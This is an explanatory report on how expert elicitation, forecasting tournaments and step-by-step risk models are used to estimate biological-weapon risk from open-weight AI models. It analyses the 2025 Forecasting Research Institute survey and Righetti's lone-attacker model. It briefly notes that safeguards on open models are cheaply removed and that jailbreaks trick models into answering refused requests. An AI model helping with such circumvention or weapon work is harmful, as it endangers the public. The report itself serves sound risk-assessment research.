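# Expert judgment and forecasting as evidence about future harms from open AI models

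## Why ask experts about harm from open models, and how is it done?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the trained numbers that determine its output, anyone can download, run and modify. Hosted models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on computers that their developers control, so the developers can refuse requests, monitor use, close accounts or withdraw the models. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this with copies that others have downloaded.

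Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US policy research institute, calls open-weight models a central part of the field that supports open research and lets organisations work without depending on an outside company. But when her team evaluated several of them, it found that their capabilities were comparable to those of the most advanced models, and that removing the safeguards that make a model refuse certain requests was trivial and cheap. The most serious worry is that such a model might help someone make a biological weapon.

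Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people with bad intentions can already do with textbooks, search engines and earlier models. Uplift is narrower and refers to how much having the AI model improves a person's performance on a task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio, dividing the performance of people who have the model by that of people who have only ordinary tools such as web search. If 4 of 40 students complete a laboratory exercise with the web alone, and 6 of 40 complete it with the web and a model, the ratio is 1.5. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have before.

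A model may give a large uplift over web search while its release adds almost no marginal risk, because an equally able model is already free to download. An uplift of 1.5 on one exercise also does not indicate how many people would use the model to do harm.

### Why direct evidence is missing

Nobody has traced an epidemic to help from an open-weight model, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that data on realised harm from AI are scarce in general, though for biological weapons the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound. That bound is loose. If an event had a constant 6% chance of happening each year, fifty years would pass without it less than one time in twenty, so a fifty-year record with no such event makes higher chances look implausible. But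 the same record is compatible with a yearly chance of 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, which would call for very different policies. The calculation also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which people who worry about AI deny.

Experiments cannot fill the gap either. A complete test would require people to make and release a weapon, which would be a crime and a danger to the public, so researchers use harmless proxy tasks instead. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that performance on a proxy does not always predict performance on the task it stands for. They want researchers to show that a proxy predicts results on similar tasks before anyone extrapolates from it. That would help, but extrapolating from the harmless task to the dangerous one would still require judgement.

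Partial tests also cover single steps of an attack. Guerra points out that getting information out of a model is one small step. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, do difficult practical work and carry out a release, facing technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. She describes the tests that her team and others build as snapshots, and says that end-to-end risk is very hard to test.

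A developer can release a hosted model gradually, watch how people use it and correct mistakes, but must decide whether to release open weights before most of the evidence is available, and can't withdraw them if that evidence later shows harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit already call on developers to assess systemic risks but largely leave the methods open. The code of practice under the EU act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

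Expert judgement is the usual stopgap in such cases, but it suits some questions better than others. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, give the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an ideal target. It can be measured in theory but not in practice, and a specialist can reason towards it from related measurements, such as toxicity in other organisms. They add that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on human behaviour. A biological attack with help from an open model raises both kinds of question. Whether a novice with a model can complete a certain laboratory procedure resembles the toxicity question. How many people will want to use the result against others, and when, depends on human behaviour, and a virologist has no obvious advantage in predicting it.

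### Surveys, elicitations and tournaments

Reports of what experts think can rest on three different kinds of exercise. The first is the opinion survey, which puts the same questions to many people, usually once, and tabulates the replies. With a good sample, a survey can show how many biologists are worried about open models. But respondents can answer without looking anything up, and the organisers cannot tell whether an answer of 1% is a considered estimate or a guess.

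The organisers of a structured elicitation treat each expert's answer as a measurement of something in the world, with its own error. Colson and Cooke reserve the term "expert elicitation" for a formal, documented procedure for obtaining and combining probabilistic judgements, which excludes asking one specialist for a best guess or informally surveying colleagues. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt at a standard procedure in 1975 and found large differences between its experts, which raised the problem of how to validate and combine their answers.

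Forecasting tournaments test how accurate people's forecasts are. Participants give probabilities for many questions whose answers will soon be known, and the organisers score those probabilities against what happened. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, began such a tournament on geopolitical questions in 2011. The Good Judgment Project, a University of Pennsylvania team, tracked its volunteers' accuracy over several years, and the best performers became known as superforecasters. Tournaments are poorly suited to questions about catastrophe, because these may stay open for years and, when the answer is "no", a person who said 0.1% scores almost the same as one who said 1%.

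Organisers mix the formats. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology also drew on people with tournament records. It therefore matters who is on a panel and why. Organisers choose domain experts for their knowledge of a subject, such as virology or biosecurity, and superforecasters for their record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, whatever their profession.

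Credentials are a weak basis for choosing experts. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, conclude that experience, publications and peer recommendations help organisers find candidates but are very poor guides to who will judge well. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which the experts' rankings of one another followed seniority and publication record, not actual performance. According to Hemming and colleagues, the best guide is past performance on closely related tasks, but organisers rarely have this information in advance. This is some reason to choose people with a forecasting record, though it is an open question whether forecasting elections or border disputes is closely related to forecasting a rare epidemic.

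### The IDEA protocol, step by step

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is one widely applicable procedure for eliciting expert judgments. It grew out of requests from the Australian Government for better biosecurity decisions, and researchers have since used it in conservation, engineering and political forecasting. Participants in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used it to score emerging issues in biological engineering, and Murray and colleagues adopt it for estimating risks from AI.

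Hemming and colleagues recommend a panel of 10 to 20 people who differ in age, background and specialism. Beyond 6 to 12 members, the group's accuracy improves only slightly. The organisers spend most of their preparation on the questions. Each question needs an answer that somebody can later mark right or wrong, which rules out "Do open models make epidemics more likely?" A version that somebody can settle might read: "Before 1 January 2031, will an outbreak that starts from a deliberate or accidental release kill more than 10,000 people within twelve months, according to the World Health Organization?" Without the date, the threshold, the period or the named judge, two experts could interpret the question differently and mistake that for disagreement. The organisers also need a rule for outbreaks whose origin is disputed, since such disputes can last for years.

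Experts first estimate baseline risk, the forecast probability of a harm with no extra assumption about AI capabilities or policy. To find out how open models affect that risk, the organisers then ask for a conditional forecast, the probability of the harm if a developer releases the weights of a model with certain abilities. Before the panel sees these questions, at least two outside specialists should check the wording, and the panel should practise on an unrelated question. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers who plan trials for rare diseases, suggests forecasting the temperature at noon the next day.

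In the first round, called "investigate", each expert answers alone but may consult any source and talk to anyone except the other panellists. Jiang and colleagues send experts a dossier of background evidence before the session to save time. Hemming and colleagues prefer to hold such evidence back until the discussion, because experts tend to anchor on the first figures they see, even irrelevant ones.

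When the unknown is a quantity, each expert gives four numbers:

1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. the best estimate;
4. the confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the truth lies between the lowest and the highest.

The order of the questions matters because an expert who begins with a best guess tends to stay close to it, while one who starts from the extremes has to think about what could produce them. The fourth number has a floor of 50% because a lower figure would mean that the expert expects the truth to lie outside the stated range, which few people who give such a figure mean. Hemming and colleagues treat this number as a claim that can be checked against outcomes. If an expert gives 70% for ten similar ranges, the truth should fall inside seven of them. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, so events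 to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

When experts are asked whether a single event will happen, as in the question about an outbreak, they give only three numbers: the lowest plausible probability, the highest and their best guess. They aren't asked for a fourth, the probability that their probability is right, because most people find that hard to make sense of.

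Experts pick different confidence levels, so the analyst rescales their ranges to a common level before comparing them. For a best guess B, a lowest value L, a highest value U, a stated confidence C and a common level S, the new limits are B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C. For example, if an expert thinks that 30 of 100 students will complete an exercise, with limits of 20 and 50 and a confidence of 60%, the limits at a common level of 80% become about 17 and 57. Experts are asked for their own confidence levels because earlier experiments found that people are less overconfident when they have to state one.

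The panel then sees everyone's answers on a chart under code names, so that seniority and reputation do not sway anybody. A facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts share evidence and check whether they have read the question the same way, but they do not have to agree. Afterwards each expert privately gives a second estimate. The analyst combines these final answers by a formula, usually by averaging the lowest values, the best guesses and the highest values separately, and publishes the individual estimates next to the result.

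Hemming and colleagues illustrate the effect of discussion with a panel that estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave a best guess of 0.50 or less, but the remaining expert's much higher figure raised the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, changed their answers, and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true value of 0.14. Much also depended on the formula for combining the answers, since the median (the middle answer when they are put in order) was already 0.50 or less before the discussion.

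### Delphi and Cooke's method

IDEA is a modified form of an older procedure, the Delphi method. Delphi was meant to avoid the tendency of committees to follow whoever talks most, since how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes a procedure in which experts answer anonymously, usually by questionnaire, then receive a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A statistic of the final answers represents the group's opinion. In most of the experiments, opinions converged markedly from round to round.

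However, convergence does not show that the estimates are accurate. Participants may move towards the middle because of a good argument or simply because it is the middle, and the final figures look the same either way. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and lacked scientific validation, and urged researchers to abandon it except as an informal aid to thinking. The IDEA protocol keeps the anonymity and the feedback, but replaces the repeated questionnaires with one open discussion and stops at the second estimate without seeking agreement. Hemming and colleagues cite experiments in which a single discussion stage made the answers more accurate.

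Roger Cooke objects that expert panels ask the public to trust them because of their members' titles, while almost nobody checks whether the members are good at estimating. His method, which he calls the classical model, therefore mixes two kinds of question. Target questions cover the unknowns under study. Calibration questions come from the same field and have answers that the analysts know, or soon will, but the experts do not. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, which provide a median and a range that the expert believes has a 90% chance of containing the truth.

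These three figures divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert judges uncertainty well, the true value should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. To test this over M calibration questions, the analyst computes 2M × Σ s ln(s/p), where s is the share of true values that fell in each interval and p is the expected share. A larger result means a worse fit. A standard table (the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, which is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Colson and Cooke illustrate the idea with a simpler count. Over ten questions, one true value should fall outside a well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges on average. The probability that three or more do so by chance is 0.07, for four or more it is 0.01, and for five or more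 it is 0.002.

A second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, because a very wide range will almost always contain the true value but is not informative. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives zero weight to experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. Information scores typically differ between experts by a factor of about three and accuracy scores by several orders of magnitude, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor accuracy.

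Established experts often score badly. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies with 322 experts, all established in their fields, and only 87 scored above 0.05, the conventional threshold for rejecting a hypothesis. About a third scored below 0.0001. In one study, nine specialists estimated the damage that invasive species do in the Great Lakes, and their scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Combining their estimates with equal weights produced a score of 0.044. Cooke's method gave weight to only two of the nine and scored 0.928. The two combinations had similar median estimates of damage, but the equally weighted one had ranges that were 34% wider on average. Hanea and Nane (2021) similarly judge, in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, that equal weights often do well for central estimates and that performance weights are better for quantifying uncertainty.

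Hanea and Nane also warn against reading much into small differences in scores. With ten calibration questions, the highest possible score is 0.83. In their example, two experts give identical ranges and differ only in four medians. They score 0.83 and 0.39, although both are well calibrated.

The method has a deeper problem when applied to harm from open models. It assumes that experts who answer the calibration questions well will also answer the real ones well, and Hanea and Nane want both sets of questions to cover the same subject and take the same form. It is fairly easy to think of test questions about laboratory skill, such as the result of an unpublished uplift trial, but hard to think of any about people who might plan an attack. Nearly all applications also concern continuous quantities. Cooke proposed a version for events that either happen or do not, but it needs many more calibration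 questions and has seen little use. Jiang and colleagues prefer IDEA in rare diseases for a similar reason, because the field has too few known quantities to test experts on.

### Five answers, one number

Whatever the procedure, someone has to combine the experts' answers into one, and for rare events the choice of formula can matter more than the choice of experts. In an invented example, five experts put the probability of some harm at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The table shows three common ways of combining these answers, and how changing one expert's answer affects each result.

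| Way of combining | Original panel | Highest answer 20%, not 10% | Lowest answer 0.0001%, not 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Geometric mean | 0.31% | 0.36% | 0.12% |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The median depends only on the middle of the ranked answers. An analyst who reports it treats the extremes as probable errors, which protects the result from the misread questions and typing mistakes that a panel discussion is meant to catch. But a well-founded warning from one member also has no effect. If the expert who answered 10% had answered 90%, the median would be the same.

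The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, which amounts to averaging their orders of magnitude. It suits an analyst who believes that experts are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Very small answers strongly affect it, as the last column shows, and a single zero makes the result zero. The geometric mean of the five probabilities that the harm happens and the geometric mean of the five probabilities that it does not happen add up to about 98% instead of 100%. Statisticians correct this by rescaling the two means to total 100%. The result, called a logarithmic opinion pool, is 0.32% here.

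The arithmetic mean, which statisticians call a linear opinion pool, is the sum of the estimates divided by five. If a policymaker thinks each expert has a one-in-five chance of being the one who is right, then by the ordinary rules of probability the arithmetic mean is the overall probability of the harm. But the expert who said 10% supplies 88% of the total, so the mean of 2.3% poorly represents the views of a panel on which four out of five members said 1% or less.

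The difference between the median and the arithmetic mean is large enough to decide a policy. If the harm would kill a million people, the median implies an expected loss of 3,000 lives and the arithmetic mean about 23,000. A policymaker who wants to minimise expected deaths has good reason to use the arithmetic mean if the high answer reflects real knowledge, but not if they suspect that the expert who gave it misunderstood the question. No formula can settle which is the case, but the discussion round can help because the expert who answered 10% has to explain the figure.

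Weighting experts by performance, as Cooke does, still leaves the result dependent on individuals. If only the experts at 0.1% and 1% kept any weight after the calibration questions, and their weights were equal, the panel's answer would be 0.55%. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, one version of the method gave all the weight to a single expert, usually because adding anyone else diluted the best performer. If that happened on the invented panel, the answer could be any of the five figures, from 0.01% to 10%.

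Averaging experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert estimates a percentage at 15, with a 90% range from 5 to 25, and another estimates it at 50, with a 90% range from 40 to 60. The usual IDEA practice is to average the limits, which gives a range from 22.5 to 42.5, although each expert thought there was only about one chance in eight that the true value lay in that range. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a 90% range from about 6 to 59, which preserves the disagreement. Colson and Cooke find that averaging the limits is considerably less accurate. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge similar evidence but still recommend averaging the limits for now, because it is quick, participants understand it, and it requires no assumption about the shape of anyone's uncertainty.

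## What did biosecurity experts and superforecasters forecast in 2025?

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published what it called the largest study yet of expert views on how large language models, the type of AI model behind ChatGPT and Claude, might help people use biological weapons. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 domain experts and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic was, and how that would change if AI models gained certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test.

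### The panel and the questions

According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the institute looked for domain experts in the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks that specialise in biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. Over three-quarters had a doctorate, and most had studied biology or medicine. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. TIME reported that the institute questioned both groups between December 2024 and February 2025.

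The experts were not a random sample of biologists. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity, or work at biosecurity think tanks, have usually chosen to focus on this danger, so they may know more about it than other biologists and also be more inclined to think it is large.

Each participant forecast the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues at the same institute about almost the same event, counted accidents as well as attacks as human-caused. On that definition, the baseline includes the risk of a virus escaping from a legitimate laboratory without any help from AI, so it isn't an estimate of the risk from AI. A forecaster who believes that Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident would see it as a recent example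 of such an event, and might give a high baseline whatever they think of chatbots. An attack that killed 50,000 people would fall below the threshold and not count.

The researchers then described thirteen abilities that AI models might have, stated as hypothetical results of tests run in the first quarter of 2026. They asked how likely the same epidemic would be in 2028 if the tests came out that way. Because each ability is tied to a test result, the experts don't have to guess what "expert-level" or "dangerous" means. The interval of about two years leaves time for people to misuse the ability.

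One of these scenarios used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. Experts had to assume that a model matched the best of five teams of virologists. According to TIME, the test covers troubleshooting because safety experts have long thought that its difficulty holds terrorist groups back, since a group that can't work out why its experiments fail won't get far, even with good instructions. Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study at the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, told the magazine that with AI the necessary expertise "could become accessible to many, many more people".

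Another ability was strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats. The researchers also asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise living influenza virus. These last two scenarios assume much more than the VCT one, because they concern what people can do in a laboratory rather than what a model can answer in writing.

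Most experts expected the abilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the VCT by April 2025, about two months after the survey ended.

### The experts' answers

The table shows the median expert's answers. The last column converts each probability into an average waiting time, assuming the probability stays the same every year.

| Assumption | Median probability for 2028 | One such epidemic about every |
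|---|---|---|
| None (baseline risk) | 0.3% | 330 years |
| A model matches the best virology team on the VCT | 1.5% | 67 years |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 years |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA and RNA orders | 0.4% | 250 years |

A constant annual risk of 0.3% gives a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years, and an annual risk of 1.5% gives a 14% chance.

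Some of the other abilities raised the median forecast about as much as the VCT result did, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'. This agreement makes it less likely that the rise only reflects virologists' tendency to see their own field as dangerous. However, both groups responded to the same scenarios, so any error in the framing would have affected them both.

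The median for the VCT scenario was 0.25 percentage points higher than for the influenza scenario. This is odd, because a model that answers questions as well as expert virologists might help a novice in the laboratory, but in the influenza scenario half of all novices have already succeeded. The difference may be chance, or some experts may have thought that a model with such broad knowledge of virology would help with more viruses than influenza. Participants may also have applied much the same increase to any scenario in which AI had become impressive at biology, without working out what each ability would change. If so, the figures are better evidence of the panel's worry about capable models in general than of its worry about any one ability.

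In the institute's chart, the black line around each median is a 95% confidence interval for the median, which is much narrower than the range of the experts' answers. For a panel of 46, one common method sets the limits of such an interval at the 16th and 31st answers in ranked order, so the 15 lowest and 15 highest answers don't widen it, however extreme they are. The interval estimates how much the median would vary if the institute repeated the survey with another 46 similar people. It would be narrower with a larger panel, even if the members disagreed just as much, and it does not give the range in which the true risk probably lies.

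### The effect of safeguards

Williams and colleagues tested two packages of safeguards against the scenarios in which AI enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The first requires AI companies to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and add protections against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. In the second, major economies require companies that make custom DNA and RNA to screen both orders and customers. TIME reported in 2025 that no law obliged these companies to check the sequences customers sent them.

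With both packages in place, the median forecast in the 50% scenario fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the ability had added. The median in the 10% scenario also returned close to the baseline.

The safeguards might remove less than nine-tenths of the risk from AI, because the 0.3% baseline does not assume any new safeguards and screening would also hinder people who use no AI. For example, if an expert thinks screening would reduce the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%, and forecasts 0.4% for the scenario with safeguards, AI is still adding 0.2 percentage points. TIME wrote that the safeguards could bring the risk of an "AI-enabled pandemic" down to 0.4%, but the experts gave that figure for any human-caused epidemic.

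The figure of 0.4% also applies to the two packages together. Two experts could both have given this answer even if one expected nearly all of the reduction in risk to come from screening and the other expected it to come from closed weights, and they would advise a government very differently. A government that adopted only one of the packages couldn't tell from the combined figure how far the risk would fall. The institute's list of key findings mentions only protections against jailbreaks and the screening of orders, but the scenario also included closed weights. So 0.4% is not a forecast for a world in which people can freely download the most capable models.

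### What a median of 0.3% conceals

The median of 0.3% does not show how much the panel disagreed, but the later survey by Parry and colleagues shows how far apart such forecasts can be. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. But a quarter of the participants said 0.005% or less, equivalent to at most one such outbreak in 20,000 years, and a quarter said 1% or more, equivalent to at least one a century.

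The upper quartile is 200 times the lower, and half of the participants gave answers at or outside the two. The pessimists were proportionally much closer to the median than many of the optimists were. A quarter of the answers lie between the median of 0.3% and 1%, while the next quarter down is spread between 0.3% and 0.005%, a 60-fold range.

The quartiles also set a lower limit on the arithmetic mean. The top quarter of the answers were all at least 1%, so they contribute at least 0.25 percentage points to the mean. The quarter below them contributes at least 0.075 points, so the mean must be at least about 0.33%. The quartiles set no similar upper limit. If the answers in the top quarter averaged 5%, the mean would be between 1.3% and 1.6%, more than four times the median. The choice between median and mean would then matter about as much as the effect that the 2025 panel expected from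 a model that passes the VCT threshold.

The participants are also unsure of their own answers, which a single number from each person does not show. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models a narrower risk, an epidemic caused by an individual or a very small group. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.01% to 1%. This range is a typical reviewer's own uncertainty, not the spread between reviewers.

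### What a fivefold rise means

TIME headlined its report "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The factor of five is the ratio of two medians, 1.5% and 0.3%. The two medians may come from different experts, and their ratio doesn't show how many experts raised their estimates or by how much. The table shows two ways the median of an invented panel of five experts could rise from 0.3% to 1.5%.

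| Expert | Baseline | Everyone multiplies by five | Only expert C changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| C | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| D | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| E | 3% | 15% | 3% |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.08% | 5.41% | 1.32% |

In the third column, the whole panel thinks AI makes the epidemic five times more likely. In the last column, four out of five experts think it makes no difference, and the mean rises by only about a fifth. Parry and colleagues saw a mild version of this in practice. When they told participants the result of a laboratory trial and asked again about the outbreak, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although 30 of the 65 people who replied kept the same answer and nine raised theirs.

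If the 2025 panel's baseline answers were spread roughly like those in the later survey, the panel can't have been as extreme as the last column. No more than a quarter of the later survey's participants gave a baseline above 1%. A median of 1.5% requires at least half of a panel to answer 1.5% or more, so at least another quarter of the 46 experts, about a dozen, would have had to raise their estimates to 1.5% or more. This supports what Williams and colleagues told TIME, that the direction of the results is worrying even if one doubts the numbers.

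Even if every expert had multiplied their baseline by five, they would still have disagreed about how much the increase mattered. At the event's threshold of 100,000 deaths, an expert with a baseline of 0.005% would expect 5 deaths a year without the new ability and 25 with it. An expert with a baseline of 1% would expect 1,000 and 5,000. The first might reasonably think that restrictions on AI models do more harm than good, while the second would want to act quickly. Larger epidemics would raise all four numbers, but the second expert's would still be 200 times the first's.

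The ratio also doesn't show which part of the risk grows. Suppose an expert's baseline of 0.3% consists of 0.2% for laboratory accidents and 0.1% for attacks. If AI makes only attacks more likely, a total of 1.5% means the probability of an attack has risen thirteenfold, from 0.1% to 1.3%.

The baseline forecast already includes the chance that models gain the ability, so it is not a forecast for a world without capable models. An expert who puts the risk of the epidemic at 0.3% overall, and at 1.5% if a model reaches the VCT threshold in early 2026, cannot consistently give more than a 20% chance that a model will do so, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If the expert puts that chance at 10%, their implied risk is about 0.17% if no model reaches the threshold, so they consider the epidemic nine times as likely if one does.

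This larger ratio still doesn't measure the effect of the ability itself. Most participants expected no model to reach the VCT threshold before 2030. When asked to suppose that one would reach it by early 2026, they could infer that AI was advancing much faster than they had thought, and that the models of 2028 would be better at many other things too. Part of the rise to 1.5% may reflect this inference. A developer that kept virology out of a model's training data might therefore reduce the risk by less than the difference between the two forecasts.

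TIME based its headline on the inference that, since o3 had already met the condition, the risk might now be five times higher than a year earlier. That follows if the experts would respond to the real event as they said they would respond to the hypothetical one. But the real event came with other information, such as how the models were being used and how much they helped people in practice, and the experts could take this into account without contradicting their conditional forecasts.

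The institute's later survey gives some reason to doubt that most experts concluded o3 had made the epidemic five times more likely. Parry and colleagues began work on the survey after August 2025, when o3 had been past the threshold for months, and they defined the outbreak slightly more broadly, which should if anything have raised the answers. The median was still 0.3%, the same as the baseline the first panel gave before the test. The panels were different, and the answers were so widely spread that the medians could easily differ by chance. The later participants may also not have known about the VCT result. But if most experts had reached that conclusion about o3, one would expect a higher median.

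The later participants still thought that practical skill mattered. Their median risk estimate was 1.3% if half of the novices in a hypothetical new trial completed three basic laboratory tasks, and 0.3% if only 5% did. The first panel gave a very similar figure, 1.25%, for a world in which half of non-experts could synthesise influenza virus. The institute told TIME that it would also ask the original experts its questions again, to find out whether their estimates had risen as they had predicted.

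## Can a risk estimate be built from judgments about each step?

Each member of the 2025 panel gave a single probability for a long chain of events. When two of them disagreed, it was impossible to tell from their figures whether they differed about laboratory skill, terrorists or epidemics. An analyst can locate such disagreements through decomposition, which means splitting the harm into stages, getting an estimate for each stage and multiplying the estimates together.

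In their general methodology, Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often somebody starts the sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence succeeds, and the harm if it does. For deliberate misuse, they split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. For example, if 200 groups each attempt 5 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage, the expected loss is 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year.

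The analyst can split the 2% further. If an attack needs every one of several steps, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If attackers can try several routes and need only one to work, the analyst multiplies the routes' chances of failure and subtracts the result from 1. Two independent routes with chances of 10% and 20% give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%.

Every estimate also has a range, and the ranges have to be carried through to the total. Analysts can do this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose five factors each have a 90% range from half the best estimate to double it. If errors in the five factors are unrelated, the top of the middle 90% of the results is about 22 times the bottom. Multiplying the five lowest values together, and then the five highest,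 would give a range whose top is 1,024 times its bottom, but all five factors are very unlikely to be at the same extreme at once.

### A model of a lone attacker

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy non-profit GovAI, used this method to estimate the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He left out states, larger organisations and diseases that do not spread from person to person. He chose these attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them.

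Six factors multiply to give the expected number of deaths a year.

| Factor | Main sources | Strength of evidence, according to Righetti |
|---|---|---|
| People with enough training and money | US statistics on education and wealth, scaled up to the world | High |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | Case studies, expert interviews, the survey by Williams and colleagues | Low |
| Share of those who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory | His own judgement, informed by interviews | Medium |
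| Share who would try in a given year | Surveys of support for violence, records of attacks, the same survey | Low |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | Interviews and published reviews | Low |
| Deaths if it does | Records of natural epidemics | High |

The evidence is strongest at the ends of the chain. For the factors in between, Righetti often had to reason from a reference class, a set of comparable events with known outcomes. For instance, to estimate how many would-be attackers succeed in the laboratory, he needed to know how long they would keep trying. He looked at past terrorist plots and at how lone attackers had prepared, then checked the result against studies of how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that about a third of people who put in one month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% would continue for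 a year. An AI model that only helped people prepared to work for a year would add little risk, because most attackers would have given up by then.

The chance that an attack causes an epidemic is itself the product of three judgments, 40%, 50% and 80%, which comes to 16%. He rounded this to about 20%. He gave little weight to the survey on this point because its answers were split between two extremes and some participants had misread the question. He relied heavily on private conversations with experts, which readers cannot check.

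### What makes the estimate rise sevenfold

Righetti then supposed that AI models had passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus in a laboratory within three months from about 1% to 11%. In the second, a panel of judges rates the attack plans that graduates produce with AI as satisfactory. If nobody adds new safeguards, Righetti's estimate of the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

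The next table shows his rounded figures for three groups of people, before and after AI passes the tests. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
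| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

The totals are about 0.008 attacks a year before and 0.057 after. Multiplying by the 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic gives 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the published results. (His tables label the third row as the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, but his text defines it as a success rate, and only that reading comes close to both results.)

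People with doctorates account for about three-quarters of expected attacks before the tests, while science graduates account for 60% afterwards. The number of capable people rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups whose members are less likely to attempt an attack.

The trial result alone explains less than half of this rise. If the only change in the table is that 11% of graduates can make a virus instead of 1%, the annual probability rises from 0.16% to about 0.47%. The rest comes from Righetti's further assumptions that AI would double the success rate of people with doctorates, multiply everyone else's by ten, and make graduates and others twice as willing to try, since people may be more tempted by something they expect to work. Without the last assumption, the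 total would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. All three assumptions are plausible, but a trial on science graduates can't test them.

The second test does not directly affect the numbers. Righetti assumes that better planning would roughly cancel out the newcomers' lower ability, so the share who overcome the other obstacles stays the same. A reader who disagreed could change that one row and keep the rest.

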